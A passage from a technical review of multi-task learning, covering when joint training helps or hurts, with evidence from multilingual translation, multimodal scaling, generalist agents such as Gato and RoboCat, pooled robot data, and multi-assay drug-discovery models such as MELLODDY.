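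The best groups of tasks to train together were hard to predict, and they changed with the size of the network and the amount of data. A task that was useful for pretraining before fine-tuning on another wasn't necessarily useful to train alongside it. So a laboratory can't rely on a small experiment to choose the groups for a large model. In drug discovery, the benefit of joint training also depends on the tasks and data. *A Survey of Multi-task Learning Methods in Chemoinformatics* (Sosnin, Vashurina and colleagues, 2018) reports that correlated properties help each other when the molecules are similar, while uncorrelated properties do harm.

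### Translation

Machine translation is the clearest large-scale case, because the tasks are similar but have vastly different amounts of data. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained one model on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages, and compared it with separate models for individual languages.

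Translation improved substantially for languages with little data, by about 5 BLEU points on average for those with the least. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For languages with a lot of data, the shared model tended to do worse than specialist models, and the gap widened as more languages were added. Larger networks recovered much of this loss. These results fit the averaging example in the previous section.

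*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation model with 6 billion weights that beat separate models on every language pair. The separate models had only 350 million weights each, which is probably enough for a language with few examples. For French or German, which have many, a larger separate model might have matched the shared one, so the result doesn't show that training on many languages together helped those two.

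Models trained on many languages have the same problem. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called it the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. When they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100 without enlarging the network, average accuracy on the original 7 fell from 71.8% to 67.7% in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Two years later, Goyal, Du and colleagues trained larger versions, with up to 10.7 billion weights. These did slightly better than a well-known English-only model on several English tests and also handled 99 other languages, but they were again far larger than the specialist.

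In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the causes of interference between languages. They found that the important factors were model size, the amount of data, and each language pair's share of that data. Serious interference occurred mainly in models that were very small for their amount of data, and ordinary models with less than a billion weights mostly avoided it. Conflicting gradients may still explain how a small model fails, but a sensible model size and a well-chosen data mixture removed most of the harm.

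### Pretraining and the number of tasks

By 2020, the standard approach in language research was to pretrain a model on unlabelled text and then fine-tune it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the T5 model, compared this approach directly with joint training. Every task, including translation and question answering, took text as input and produced text as output, so one network could train on all of them without separate heads.

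Joint training mostly did worse than pretraining followed by fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, fine-tuning after pretraining scored 83.3, while mixing all the tasks in equal proportions from the start scored 76.1 with the same total number of training steps. Better mixtures narrowed the gap but didn't close it on most tasks, even though a generous rule let the researchers pick a different saved copy of the joint model for each task, much as Caruana had recommended.

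Raffel and colleagues then combined the two approaches, training on the unlabelled text and all the tasks together before fine-tuning on each task. This scored 83.1, about the same as the standard method. So the extra tasks did little harm when followed by fine-tuning. They didn't help much either, presumably because the model could already learn most of what the labelled tasks had in common from the unlabelled text.

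Later studies used more tasks and found more benefit. *Muppet* (2021) added a stage of joint training on about 50 labelled data sets between pretraining and fine-tuning. With few tasks, this stage could make the final models worse, but beyond a threshold, usually above 15 tasks, results improved steadily as tasks were added. Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) trained *ExT5* on 107 tasks, and it beat comparable T5 models on several collections of tests. They also tried to choose the best subset of tasks by hand but found no straightforward way to do it. Simply adding more tasks worked well.

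This makes small negative results less informative than they look, because a study that combines three scientific tasks and sees a loss might have too few tasks to reach the threshold. But the threshold comes from studies whose tasks were all in text and followed pretraining on text, so those tasks had much more in common from the start than tasks drawn from chemistry, genetics and climate science.

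### When modalities compete

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, looked at data that differ more. They ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted everything to *tokens*, the small units that language models process, and trained models with 8 million to 30 billion weights. For a pair of modalities, they modelled the loss as

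joint loss = average of the two specialists' losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the total number of tokens from both modalities, and C is the most that the two modalities can help each other. The last two terms measure competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. The modalities help each other on balance when C is larger than the sum of those two terms. Each specialist is as large as the joint model, so the specialists have twice as many weights in total.

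For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that competition would end at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the corresponding speech-only and text-only models. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

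But they tested only this pair at that size, and the formula partly assumes the conclusion. Its competition terms always shrink towards zero as the model grows, so any pair with a positive C must eventually cross over, though perhaps only at a size too large to train in practice. The formula also describes only the average loss across both modalities, so it can miss a decline in one of them.

The competition was visible during training. In one model with 2.7 billion weights, the loss on speech stopped improving for around 15,000 steps while the average loss kept falling smoothly. Such pauses, which a developer watching only the average would miss, became rarer in larger models.

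### What newer work has changed

Experiments in 2026 suggest that competition is less of a problem for language than the 2023 results implied, at least when the other modality is images or video. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained every model on the same 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed for models with 71 million to 3 billion active weights.

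They also estimated how much computation a mixed model needs to match a text-only model's text loss. The table sets the text-only requirement at 100.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Computation spent on text | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 104.7 |
| 20 | 91.5 | 109.8 |
| 30 | 89.9 | 116.9 |

With 30 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens, the model needs about 10% less text computation, but processing the images takes more computation than this saves. Transfer to text is therefore slightly positive when the comparison holds text data equal, but a text-only model does better on text when total computation is equal. These estimates come from curves fitted to the training loss, and some rely on extrapolation.

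Wu and colleagues found a clear improvement in one skill. Models that had trained on images did better on mazes and maps described entirely in words. The advantage was marginal in the smallest models and grew with model size, but it didn't show up in the average over 16 benchmarks.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Language Modeling* that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image generation, but adding visual data had little effect on text performance. Counterintuitively, a model trained on text and silent video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a text-only model, while one trained on text and captioned images did worse. They attribute the worse result to the captions, which read very differently from web pages.

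They also tested whether adding other kinds of data can help more than adding data for the target task. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Others trained on only 20 billion of those tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text, and all of them answered questions more accurately. In robot navigation, adding 50 billion tokens of general data likewise helped more than adding 50 billion tokens of navigation data. The models had probably already learned most of what they could from the specialised data, so more of it added little.

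These findings conflict with the 2023 formula less than they seem to. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied speech with text and averaged the two losses, while the newer papers mostly measure the effect on text alone. Tong and colleagues also gave text and images separate layers in parts of the network, which improved results on both compared with sharing every layer. Separate layers may therefore have removed some of the competition between modalities that the earlier models needed scale to overcome.

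Training on more kinds of data still doesn't help with every task. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small models on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a digit in a picture to a digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, which requires both inputs. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings never improved this task, although they helped the models identify digits that either modality could reveal. Paired examples didn't help either until the model had about 2,900 of them and had trained on roughly 40,000 in total, counting repeats. If this holds for larger models, adding separate collections of data won't teach a model how they relate.

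Across these studies, sharing a model between tasks usually did less harm to larger models, and tasks with little data usually gained most. How related the tasks were also mattered, but researchers often misjudged it. Silent video combined better with web text than captions did, and the best groups of vision tasks in Standley's study changed with the size of the network. A developer choosing what to train a scientific model on can rely more safely on scale than on a judgement about which subjects belong together.

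## What did Gato and later generalist agents show?

Gato is an agent, a model that takes actions as well as making predictions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it in 2022 to test whether one set of weights could play video games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm. Gato was trained on 604 tasks, most of which involved controlling something, whereas MultiModel had combined eight language, speech and image tasks five years earlier.

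### How Gato works

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts the next token in a sequence. They turned every kind of data into one stream:

- Text becomes word fragments, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into lists of numbers.
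- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the torque (turning force) on a robot's joint, go into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, and the bin's number plus 32,000 is the token.

A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Token 3 could stand for a word fragment or a button, depending on the tokens around it.

For each moment of a game or robot task, the sequence contains the observations, then a separator, then the actions. Gato is trained to predict only the text and the actions. When it plays a game, it predicts an action as tokens, the program converts them into a button press, and the next screen is added to the sequence. Different tasks can look identical at the start, so the researchers usually began the sequence with part of a recorded demonstration to indicate which task they wanted.

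Of Gato's 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, which made up 85% of the training data in each batch. The other eight were collections of text and images, which made up the remaining 15%. Gato had only 1.2 billion weights because it had to choose a real robot's actions 20 times a second. PaLM, a language model from the same year, had 540 billion.

Gato learned by imitation, and its control data came mostly from specialist agents that had learned by trial and error. Reed and colleagues found it best to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. Researchers therefore had to train the specialists first, and copying them gave Gato little chance of beating them.

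### Gato against specialists

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the specialist that supplied the data. Gato passed 50 on more than 450 tasks. However, 254 of the control tasks were levels of DM Lab, a set of 3D worlds where Gato averaged 91, so DM Lab strongly affects the count. On 51 Atari video games, Gato averaged only 31.

The Atari games also provide a nearly matched comparison. Reed and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design and size as Gato, on those 51 games alone. Gato reached the average human score in 23 games, and the Atari-only network did so in 44. In the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, the agents whose recordings it learned from were also worse than the average human, so it did about as well as imitation allowed.

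Gato and the specialist may have had different amounts of relevant training. The 51 games supplied 9.5% of Gato's training data, so a specialist trained for equally long would have seen about ten times as much data from them. The other tasks may have taken up Gato's capacity, training time, or both. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, and performance improved steadily with size across their three models, which ranged from 79 million to 1.2 billion weights.

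### Does pretraining on other domains help with a new task?

To test transfer to new tasks, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks. They pretrained some models on all the remaining data, some only on other tasks from the same domain, and some only on text and images. They fine-tuned these models, and one with no pretraining, on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each new task. All the models had 364 million weights, to save compute.

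| Held-out task | Best preparation | Text and images only, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing a pole upright on a moving cart | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly: fit parts together with a simulated arm | All data, slightly ahead of same domain | Worse |
| DM Lab: collect apples in the right order | All data and same domain about equal | Better |
| Boxing: an Atari game | No pretraining | Worse |

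Cartpole and assembly involve no images, which may be why pretraining on text and images didn't help. The advantage of pretraining on all the data probably came from other control tasks, some of them closely related. For assembly, the full dataset included two more collections of simulated robots that ran on the same physics engine.

In the DM Lab task, pretraining on that domain alone brought the model close to the maximum reward of 19, so extra data could add little. Pretraining on only text and images also helped, possibly because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural. The Atari game Boxing looks very different from the other data, and even pretraining on other Atari games didn't help.

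The comparison between broad and narrow pretraining is well matched, since the models had the same size, demonstrations and fine-tuning settings. The comparison with no pretraining is less fair, because every model used the same low learning rate, which suits small adjustments to a trained network better than learning from random weights. This makes it more surprising that the model without pretraining performed best on boxing.

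### The block-stacking result

Gato's most impressive gain was on a real robot arm. Gato had been pretrained on data of the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. To teach it to stack blue on green, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations in under three hours and fine-tuned Gato on them, along with some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5% (one of 200).

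This result is weak evidence that breadth helped, because Gato had already trained on 387,000 simulated and about 15,000 real episodes of red-on-blue stacking. It shows that practising a very similar task first helps. A comparison with a model pretrained on stacking alone would have tested whether Atari games and image captions contributed anything.

Reed and colleagues compared models pretrained on different data in a simulated task, stacking blocks with unfamiliar shapes. The model pretrained only on stacking did best overall. Even a model pretrained on a single unrelated set of control tasks did better than the one pretrained on all the data, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations. Reed and colleagues suggest that Gato wasn't using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

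### RoboCat

RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) has the same general design and size as Gato but was trained on 240 robot-arm tasks instead of games and conversation. It gets its instructions as a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl.

To measure transfer, the RoboCat researchers trained RoboCat-lim, a model of the same size, on a subset of the stacking and building tasks. The full RoboCat had higher success rates on the tasks that both models had trained on. It also adapted better to new tasks, such as putting fruit into a bowl, probably because its extra training included lifting fruit. The comparison is well matched and shows positive transfer. But the reported rates are averages over groups of similar tasks, which can hide losses on individual tasks, and much of the extra data came from similar arms handling similar objects.

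The limited model also adds to the doubts about Gato's stacking result. When fine-tuned on the same 500 real demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking, it reached 88%, compared with Gato's 60%, without any training on games or conversation. It did have the advantage of having trained on those block shapes before.

Bousmalis and colleagues also compared RoboCat with specialists, which they made by trying 59 versions of large image-recognition networks and fine-tuning the best two on each task separately. RoboCat did better on most tasks, but it had 1.2 billion weights, compared with 438 million and 197 million for the specialists. A RoboCat with 364 million weights roughly matched the full model at simulated stacking. It was at least as good as the specialists at building pyramids but worse at building towers. Some of the full model's advantage on the harder tasks therefore came from its size.

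On a standard test with five sets of block shapes, RoboCat averaged 80%, specialists trained for stacking 79%, and Gato 78%. The differences were large on some individual sets. RoboCat beat the specialists 87% to 75% on the first set but trailed them 68% to 88% on the fifth.

Bousmalis and colleagues improved RoboCat further by fine-tuning copies on new tasks, recording the copies' attempts at those tasks, and adding the recordings to the training data. In a small controlled test, this raised the success rate on all four tasks tested. The gain came from extra data on the target tasks, which a specialist model could also have used, so it isn't evidence of positive transfer.

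### Pooling data from many robots

Laboratories usually collect robot data for one machine at a time. For *Open X-Embodiment* ("embodiment" means the robot's body), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 data sets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 types of robot and over a million recorded episodes. They then trained two existing models, RT-1 and RT-2, on pooled data from nine kinds of arm, and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1 has 35 million weights. RT-2 has up to 55 billion and starts from a model trained on images and text from the web.

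For laboratories with little data, pooling helped a lot. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method on four of five small data sets, and its average success rate was 50% higher, both than those methods and than an RT-1 trained on each data set separately. On large data sets, RT-1-X did worse than RT-1:

| Test | RT-1, one data set | RT-1-X, pooled data | Transfer gain, RT-1 to RT-1-X | RT-2-X, pooled data |
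|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | −22% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | −4% | 30% |
| Google robot, six skills | 92% | 73% | −238% | 91% |

The percentages are success rates, while the transfer gain is calculated from failure rates. On the Google robot, the failure rate rose from 8% to 27%. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design and size, so this is a matched comparison. As in multilingual translation, performance improved where there was little data and fell where there was a lot.

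O'Neill and colleagues conclude that pooled data can help even where data is plentiful, if the model is large enough. The table only partly supports this. RT-2-X was clearly better than RT-1 in one of the three tests, the one at Stanford. It also had about 1,600 times as many weights and the web pretraining, which could explain that result even if the data from other robots didn't help.

A better test of the pooled data compares RT-2 with RT-2-X, which both have 55 billion weights and were pretrained on the web. O'Neill and colleagues asked the Google robot to perform skills that appeared only in the WidowX arm's data. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded 27.3% of the time, and RT-2-X, trained on the pool, succeeded 75.8% of the time. When they removed the WidowX data from the pool, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain probably came from the other arm's data. On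 unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, however, the two models were about equal, at 62% and 61%. O'Neill and colleagues attribute RT-2's already strong performance there to its web pretraining.

Model size mattered here too, as an RT-2-X with 5 billion weights scored only 14.5% on the transferred skills. Web pretraining was also essential. Of two 5-billion-weight models that were also given a short history of images, the one with web pretraining scored 48.7% and the one trained from scratch scored 0%. In Gato's assembly task, by contrast, pretraining on text and images hurt performance, but that task involved no pictures, while RT-2-X works from camera images and written instructions.

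### Newer evidence on transfer between robots

Recent models show the same kind of skill transfer. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a test of three robots, each attempting tasks recorded only on another robot. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly, while a model trained on data from all three with a method called Motion Transfer did much better. The single-robot models were a weak baseline, since they had no examples of those tasks. The benefit also depended on how much data each robot already had.

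When the robot does have examples, the advantage over a specialist is smaller. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes an earlier model in the same series, which was trained on one type of two-armed robot and then fine-tuned on a small amount of data from two others. On familiar tasks it matched or slightly outperformed a strong single-task specialist. It was far better when the researchers changed the scene, the starting positions or the shapes of objects.

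*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that joint training can hurt performance. It compares robots trained separately with robots trained together on recorded attempts at walking. With expert recordings, the two approaches did equally well. When the data contained many poor attempts, joint training helped four-legged robots but made the two-legged H1 and G1 much worse. Most of the data came from four-legged robots, and few of the other robots resembled H1 or G1. The poor attempts did not cause this drop when each robot trained alone, so the loss came from combining bad data with very different bodies.

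The variety of robots in a model's training data can matter more than the amount of data when the model must control a robot it has never seen. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports that training on more types of body improved walking on unseen ones, while more data from the same bodies helped less and less. The tests covered only flat ground, and only two of the robots were real. *OmniAct* (2026) likewise reports that results on unseen simulated robots improved with the number of bodies in training. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cautions that researchers will need to vary bodies, tasks and environments systematically to find out how far such gains extend.

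Pooling data from different robots may not help if the model can't relate one robot's actions to another's. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on about 6,000 demonstrations from one robot and 130 from another, then testing the second robot on new tasks. Success fell to 7.5% without the shared format for actions, and to 12.5% when only the part describing the gripper's movements was removed. Open X-Embodiment aligned actions much more crudely, and the same command could cause very different movements on different robots, so its results may understate what pooling can achieve.

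Success rates also don't measure the work of adapting a model to a new robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two systems with the same success rate may need very different amounts of calibration and safety work on the target robot. A generalist that matches a specialist's success rate could therefore take more or less work to deploy.

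### How far these results apply to science

These agents are only indirect evidence about scientific models, because they didn't predict the properties of molecules, genes or fluids. Training on data from many robots is most like training on several assays of the same molecules, because different robot arms share objects, goals and the laws of motion, and a laboratory with little data can benefit from what others have recorded. The robot studies give little reason to expect that a toxicity model would improve by also training on rainfall data.

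Gato's mixture of games, robots and captions is closer to that case, but it differs from a scientific model in two ways that may have made transfer look worse. Gato had to be small enough to control a robot in real time, whereas a chemist can usually wait a minute for a prediction, so a scientific generalist could be far larger. Gato also learned by copying specialists, while a scientific model learns from measurements and could in principle outperform any existing specialist.

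Gato's problem was also easier than learning many scientific domains because many of its control tasks involved simulated bodies that obeyed the same mechanics, which probably helped with cartpole and assembly. Scientific domains obey common laws too, but their data rarely makes the connection so direct.

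## Do chemistry models trained on many assays beat single-assay models?

Drug discovery suits joint training better than robotics does, because the input is always a molecule and only the property being predicted changes. A company may test much of the same compound library against hundreds of proteins over the years. Chemists have compared joint and single-assay networks on such data for more than a decade. The joint networks have usually performed better, but their advantage shrinks as the comparison gets stricter.

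### From molecule to prediction

Many of these networks receive a molecule as a *fingerprint*, a list of zeros and ones that records which small fragments it contains. A program starts at each atom other than hydrogen and works outwards along the bonds. In ethanol, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, the program starting at the oxygen collects the oxygen alone, then the oxygen with the neighbouring carbon, then the whole chain. A formula converts each fragment into a position in the list, and the program writes a 1 there. The list has a fixed length, often a thousand or more positions, so two different fragments are sometimes assigned the same position and the network can't tell them apart.

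The fingerprint then passes through a shared trunk to one output per assay, which gives the probability that the compound is active in that assay. Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues (2015), at Stanford University and Google, found that the width of the trunk's last layer matters. Many of their assays had only tens or hundreds of active compounds. With one shared layer of 1,200 units, each output had 1,200 weights to fit, and the networks kept memorising their training data. Their best design had a first layer of 2,000 units and a second of 100, so each output had far fewer weights to learn.

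### The test on 259 data sets

Ramsundar and colleagues collected 259 public data sets, with 37.8 million measurements on 1.6 million compounds. The data sets came from four groups: PCBA (128 assays from a large public database), MUV (17 sets whose makers had removed common flaws), Tox21 (12 toxicity tests) and DUD-E (102 sets on proteins). Every method scored at least 0.99 on DUD-E, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

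The table shows the median AUROC in the other three groups. The "best single-assay method" is whichever of four methods did best on each assay: logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or one of two designs of single-assay network.

| Group | Joint network's design, one assay at a time | Best single-assay method | Joint network | Transfer gain over the best method |
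|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.873 | 28% |
| MUV | 0.745 | 0.781 | 0.841 | 27% |
| Tox21 | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.818 | 13% |

These gains are large even though the baseline uses the best-scoring single-assay model for each assay, which raises its score somewhat by luck. Against the same network trained on one assay at a time, the gains are 30% to 38%. The design also mattered, since on Tox21 the joint network with a single shared layer scored 0.785, slightly below an ordinary random forest.

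Ramsundar and colleagues estimate that the best single-assay method still beat joint training on 12% to 24% of the assays.

They suspect that their test data influenced their choice of network settings. They split each data set into five random parts and tested on each part in turn, but kept no separate data for choosing the settings. They kept none because some MUV sets had only about 30 active compounds, and setting some aside could have skewed the results. They don't consider the problem serious, because changing the layer widths usually moved the scores by no more than 0.01. But the scores on MUV moved by up to 0.038, and the learning rate and the length of training mattered more than the widths.

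### More assays or more measurements?

To see how the benefit grows with more assays, Ramsundar and colleagues fixed ten assays and trained networks on those ten plus random others, up to 249 in total. They repeated this ten times. Performance on several of the fixed assays fell at first, but it later improved on all ten, and on all but one it ended up better than a single-assay network's. Average performance was still rising at 249 assays, though each addition helped less than the one before.

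A collection with more assays usually has more data too, so a second experiment varied the two independently. Its networks were trained on 10 to 82 assays and 1.6 to 23 million additional measurements. Increasing either one while holding the other fixed helped. Variety therefore helps even without more data, as it did for the walking robots trained on many bodies.

The benefit mostly didn't extend to new assays. The researchers left ten assays out of joint training, then trained a single-assay network on each, starting from the joint network's weights. Many of these networks did worse than networks trained from scratch if the joint network had been trained on only ten assays. Starting from the 249-assay network raised AUROC by about 0.01 on average, and some assays never benefited. A chemist studying a new protein would therefore gain much more by including its data in the joint training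 than by fine-tuning a finished model, at least with networks of this kind.

### Where the gain comes from

Ramsundar and colleagues looked for features of an assay that predict how much it gains from training on many assays. The type of protein made no visible difference. The best predictor they found was how often an assay's active compounds were also active in other assays, which accounted for about a third of the variation in gains on a log-odds scale but only 9% on the AUROC scale.

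In 2017, researchers at the drug company Merck published a more specific explanation. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure* (Ma, 2018) summarises the work, which Ma did with Yuting Xu and three other colleagues. They trained a network on one of 15 Merck data sets, OX2, together with each of the other 14 in turn. OX2 and OX1 are closely related receptors that help to keep people awake. Of the 3,704 molecules in the OX2 test set, 2,327 had also been tested in the OX1 assay, and the correlation between their OX1 and OX2 activities was 0.65.

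That left two possible reasons why OX1 data might help. Training on more of the relevant molecules might be enough, or their OX1 results might be necessary. The Merck team kept the molecules but replaced their OX1 activities with invented ones, which were uncorrelated with OX2 in one version and negatively correlated in another. They concluded that the network uses information from structurally similar molecules in the other assay's training data, and that this helps or hurts depending on whether the activities are correlated.

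This makes sense given how the shared layers work. They produce similar features for similar molecules, because those molecules have similar fingerprints. If molecules similar to a test molecule have OX1 results, those results shape the features the network uses to predict the test molecule's OX2 activity. These features suit both assays when the two activities are positively correlated, but when the activities are unrelated, the features carry irrelevant information that can make the OX2 predictions worse. A negative correlation is less of a problem in principle, since each output can learn to reverse the sign of a shared feature. If the OX1 assay contains no similar molecules, it should have little effect.

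Ma advises using chemical knowledge to choose the extra data. The molecules should be identical or very similar to those the chemist wants predictions for, and the extra measurement should be related to the one of interest.

The DUD-E data sets share very few molecules with the others, yet Ramsundar and colleagues report that removing them worsened results on the other groups. They suspect that DUD-E discouraged memorisation, but they give no figures for this, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on it.

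### How the split can create a gain

The Merck explanation also shows why it matters so much how researchers split their data into training and test sets. The network did well on OX2 partly because it had seen OX1 results for most of the OX2 test molecules. It would not have that help with a molecule that nobody has tested yet.

*Evaluation of multi-target deep neural network models for compound potency prediction* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath, 2021) compared four ways of dividing compounds into training and test sets. The data covered 66,977 compounds and 270 human proteins, with results for only 0.61% of the possible pairs. The networks predicted potency on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. In a "per-protein" split, each protein has its own training and test compounds, so a network can train on a compound's result for one protein and be tested on the same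 compound for another. In a "global" split, each compound is on the same side for every protein. The other two splits follow the same rules but assign whole series of related compounds instead of individual ones.

| Split | Joint network clearly better | Single-protein network clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Individual compounds, per protein | 26.0% | 4.8% |
| Individual compounds, global | 13.8% | 6.8% |
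| Whole series, per protein | 25.8% | 5.3% |
| Whole series, global | 16.9% | 10.0% |

"Clearly better" means the average error was at least 0.1 smaller, and the percentages are shares of all proteins across three repeats. In the first pair of rows, keeping each compound on one side of the split roughly halved the number of cases where joint training was clearly better. In the strictest test, joint training was clearly better in 17% of cases and clearly worse in 10%, and the difference was small in the other 73%.

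Across all four splits, the joint network's average error was 0.568, compared with 0.607 for single-protein networks, a transfer gain of 6%. But the best specialist had a lower error, 0.531. It used support vector regression, a much older method that Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath trained separately for each protein.

The joint network did best on the proteins where the single-protein network made the largest errors, which typically had 64 training compounds instead of 134. However, selecting proteins by one model's errors favours any competitor. The joint network's advantage over support vector regression on these proteins was statistically significant under both per-protein splits but neither global split.

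These results make it harder to interpret the 2015 gains. Ramsundar and colleagues split their data at random, so a compound could be in the training set for one assay and the test set for another. They did check for leakage between assays that measured the same protein, and found that those assays gained only slightly more than the rest. On their scale, the average gain is equivalent to raising an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87 for assays that shared a protein with another assay, and to 0.85 for those that didn't. They also cite strong results on the carefully cleaned MUV sets as evidence that the network wasn't just learning quirks of the experiments. But many MUV molecules are also in PCBA, so other results on the same molecules could still have helped the network.

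A stricter approach is to train on older compounds and test on newer ones, as a company would have to in practice. *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (2016), a study at Vertex Pharmaceuticals, compared this with random splits, which generally overestimate how well a model will do on future compounds. Public data rarely includes the necessary dates. Splitting by date doesn't fully separate the assays either, because a compound's OX1 result can be older than its OX2 result, as in the Merck data.

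### Ten companies, one trunk

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies tested joint training on a much larger scale in a project called MELLODDY. None of them was willing to show its data to the others, so they used *federated learning*, in which the model's updates travel between companies but the data doesn't:

1. Each company runs the current network on its own compounds and calculates how the shared trunk's weights should change.
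2. A central platform adds the ten sets of changes together, using a method that hides the individual contributions.
3. Every company applies the total to its copy of the trunk.

The outputs for each company's assays stay private, so competitors don't learn what that company is testing. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's own paper, reports that the combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays. All ten companies' models improved overall.

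Confidentiality complicated testing as well as training. Researchers would normally compare every pair of molecules to keep similar ones on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that companies can't do this across partners because the similarities are themselves confidential. One alternative is a rule that depends only on a molecule's own core structure, which each company can apply alone.

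The improvements were modest. One of the project's measures, "relative improvement of proximity to perfection", is essentially the transfer gain. hdpharm's *Paper comment* (2023), a chemist's blog post on the published paper, reports improvements of over 4% for predicting whether compounds are active and over 2% for predicting numerical values, with maximums of 12.5% and 4.8%. If a model scores 0.50 out of 1, closing 4% of the gap to a perfect score raises it to 0.52.

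The second measure, *conformal efficiency*, is the share of compounds for which a model can give a single label at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. For each compound, the method produces the set of labels that it can't rule out at that level. If both "active" and "inactive" remain, the prediction is of no use. Efficiency can be calculated without laboratory results for the compounds. hdpharm reports a median improvement of 5.5% and notes that even this could mean tens of thousands more usable predictions in a library of a million compounds. Most of these are predictions that a compound is inactive, though, which are less valuable than finding new active ones. The measure also assumes that new compounds resemble the ones used to set the confidence level, which may not be true across ten companies' collections.

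MELLODDY's figures measure what nine other companies' data added to each company's own network, which it had already trained on thousands of its own assays. They therefore don't include the benefit of joint training within a single company. The project's paper reports diminishing returns as the data grew, consistent with the flattening curve in the 2015 study.

In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), a former AstraZeneca scientist says that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those with less gained more. The same pattern appears in translation and robotics, and it means that the companies with the most useful data have the least reason to share it.

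Gains were much larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body processes a drug) and safety tests. Companies probably run similar tests of these kinds on many of their compounds, whereas an assay for a particular protein may have no counterpart at other companies. That would fit the Merck finding that correlated measurements are the ones that help.

MELLODDY also tested whether better task weights would increase the gains. Humbeck, Morawietz and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Overweight Weights*, tried several weighting schemes on data from six of the companies, each with 3,000 to 26,000 tasks. No scheme did considerably better than equal weights for all the companies, and some did much worse. Giving more weight to tasks with similar numbers of active and inactive compounds significantly worsened results on 74% of tasks on average. This adds scientific data to the evidence from Kurin and colleagues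 that a plain sum is hard to beat.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab, a successor to MELLODDY, gives outside companies access to its models in return for training on their data. It has accepted only about 50 of more than 600 applicants, partly to avoid unbalanced contributions. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that companies might do better to generate new public data together, because they mainly lack diverse data.

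### When the tasks have little in common

The Merck explanation implies that training on two tasks together helps little when they share no similar examples and depend on different properties of the input. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) provides a test of this outside drug discovery. Its data covers the electrical resistivity of 52,388 alloys, the hardness of 800, and whether 840 form a glass-like (amorphous) solid. Few alloys have more than one of these measurements.

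Joint training made both numerical predictions worse. A network with a plain shared trunk scored an R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.842 on resistivity, compared with 0.897 for a separate network. On hardness it scored 0.724, compared with 0.832. Kang also tried a version that learns how much each task should draw on the others, and the learned weights were close to zero. The training procedure penalised large weights, though, so this is weaker evidence that the tasks had little to gain from each other.

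The imbalance between the tasks explains much of the damage. Kang repeated the joint training with fewer resistivity measurements:

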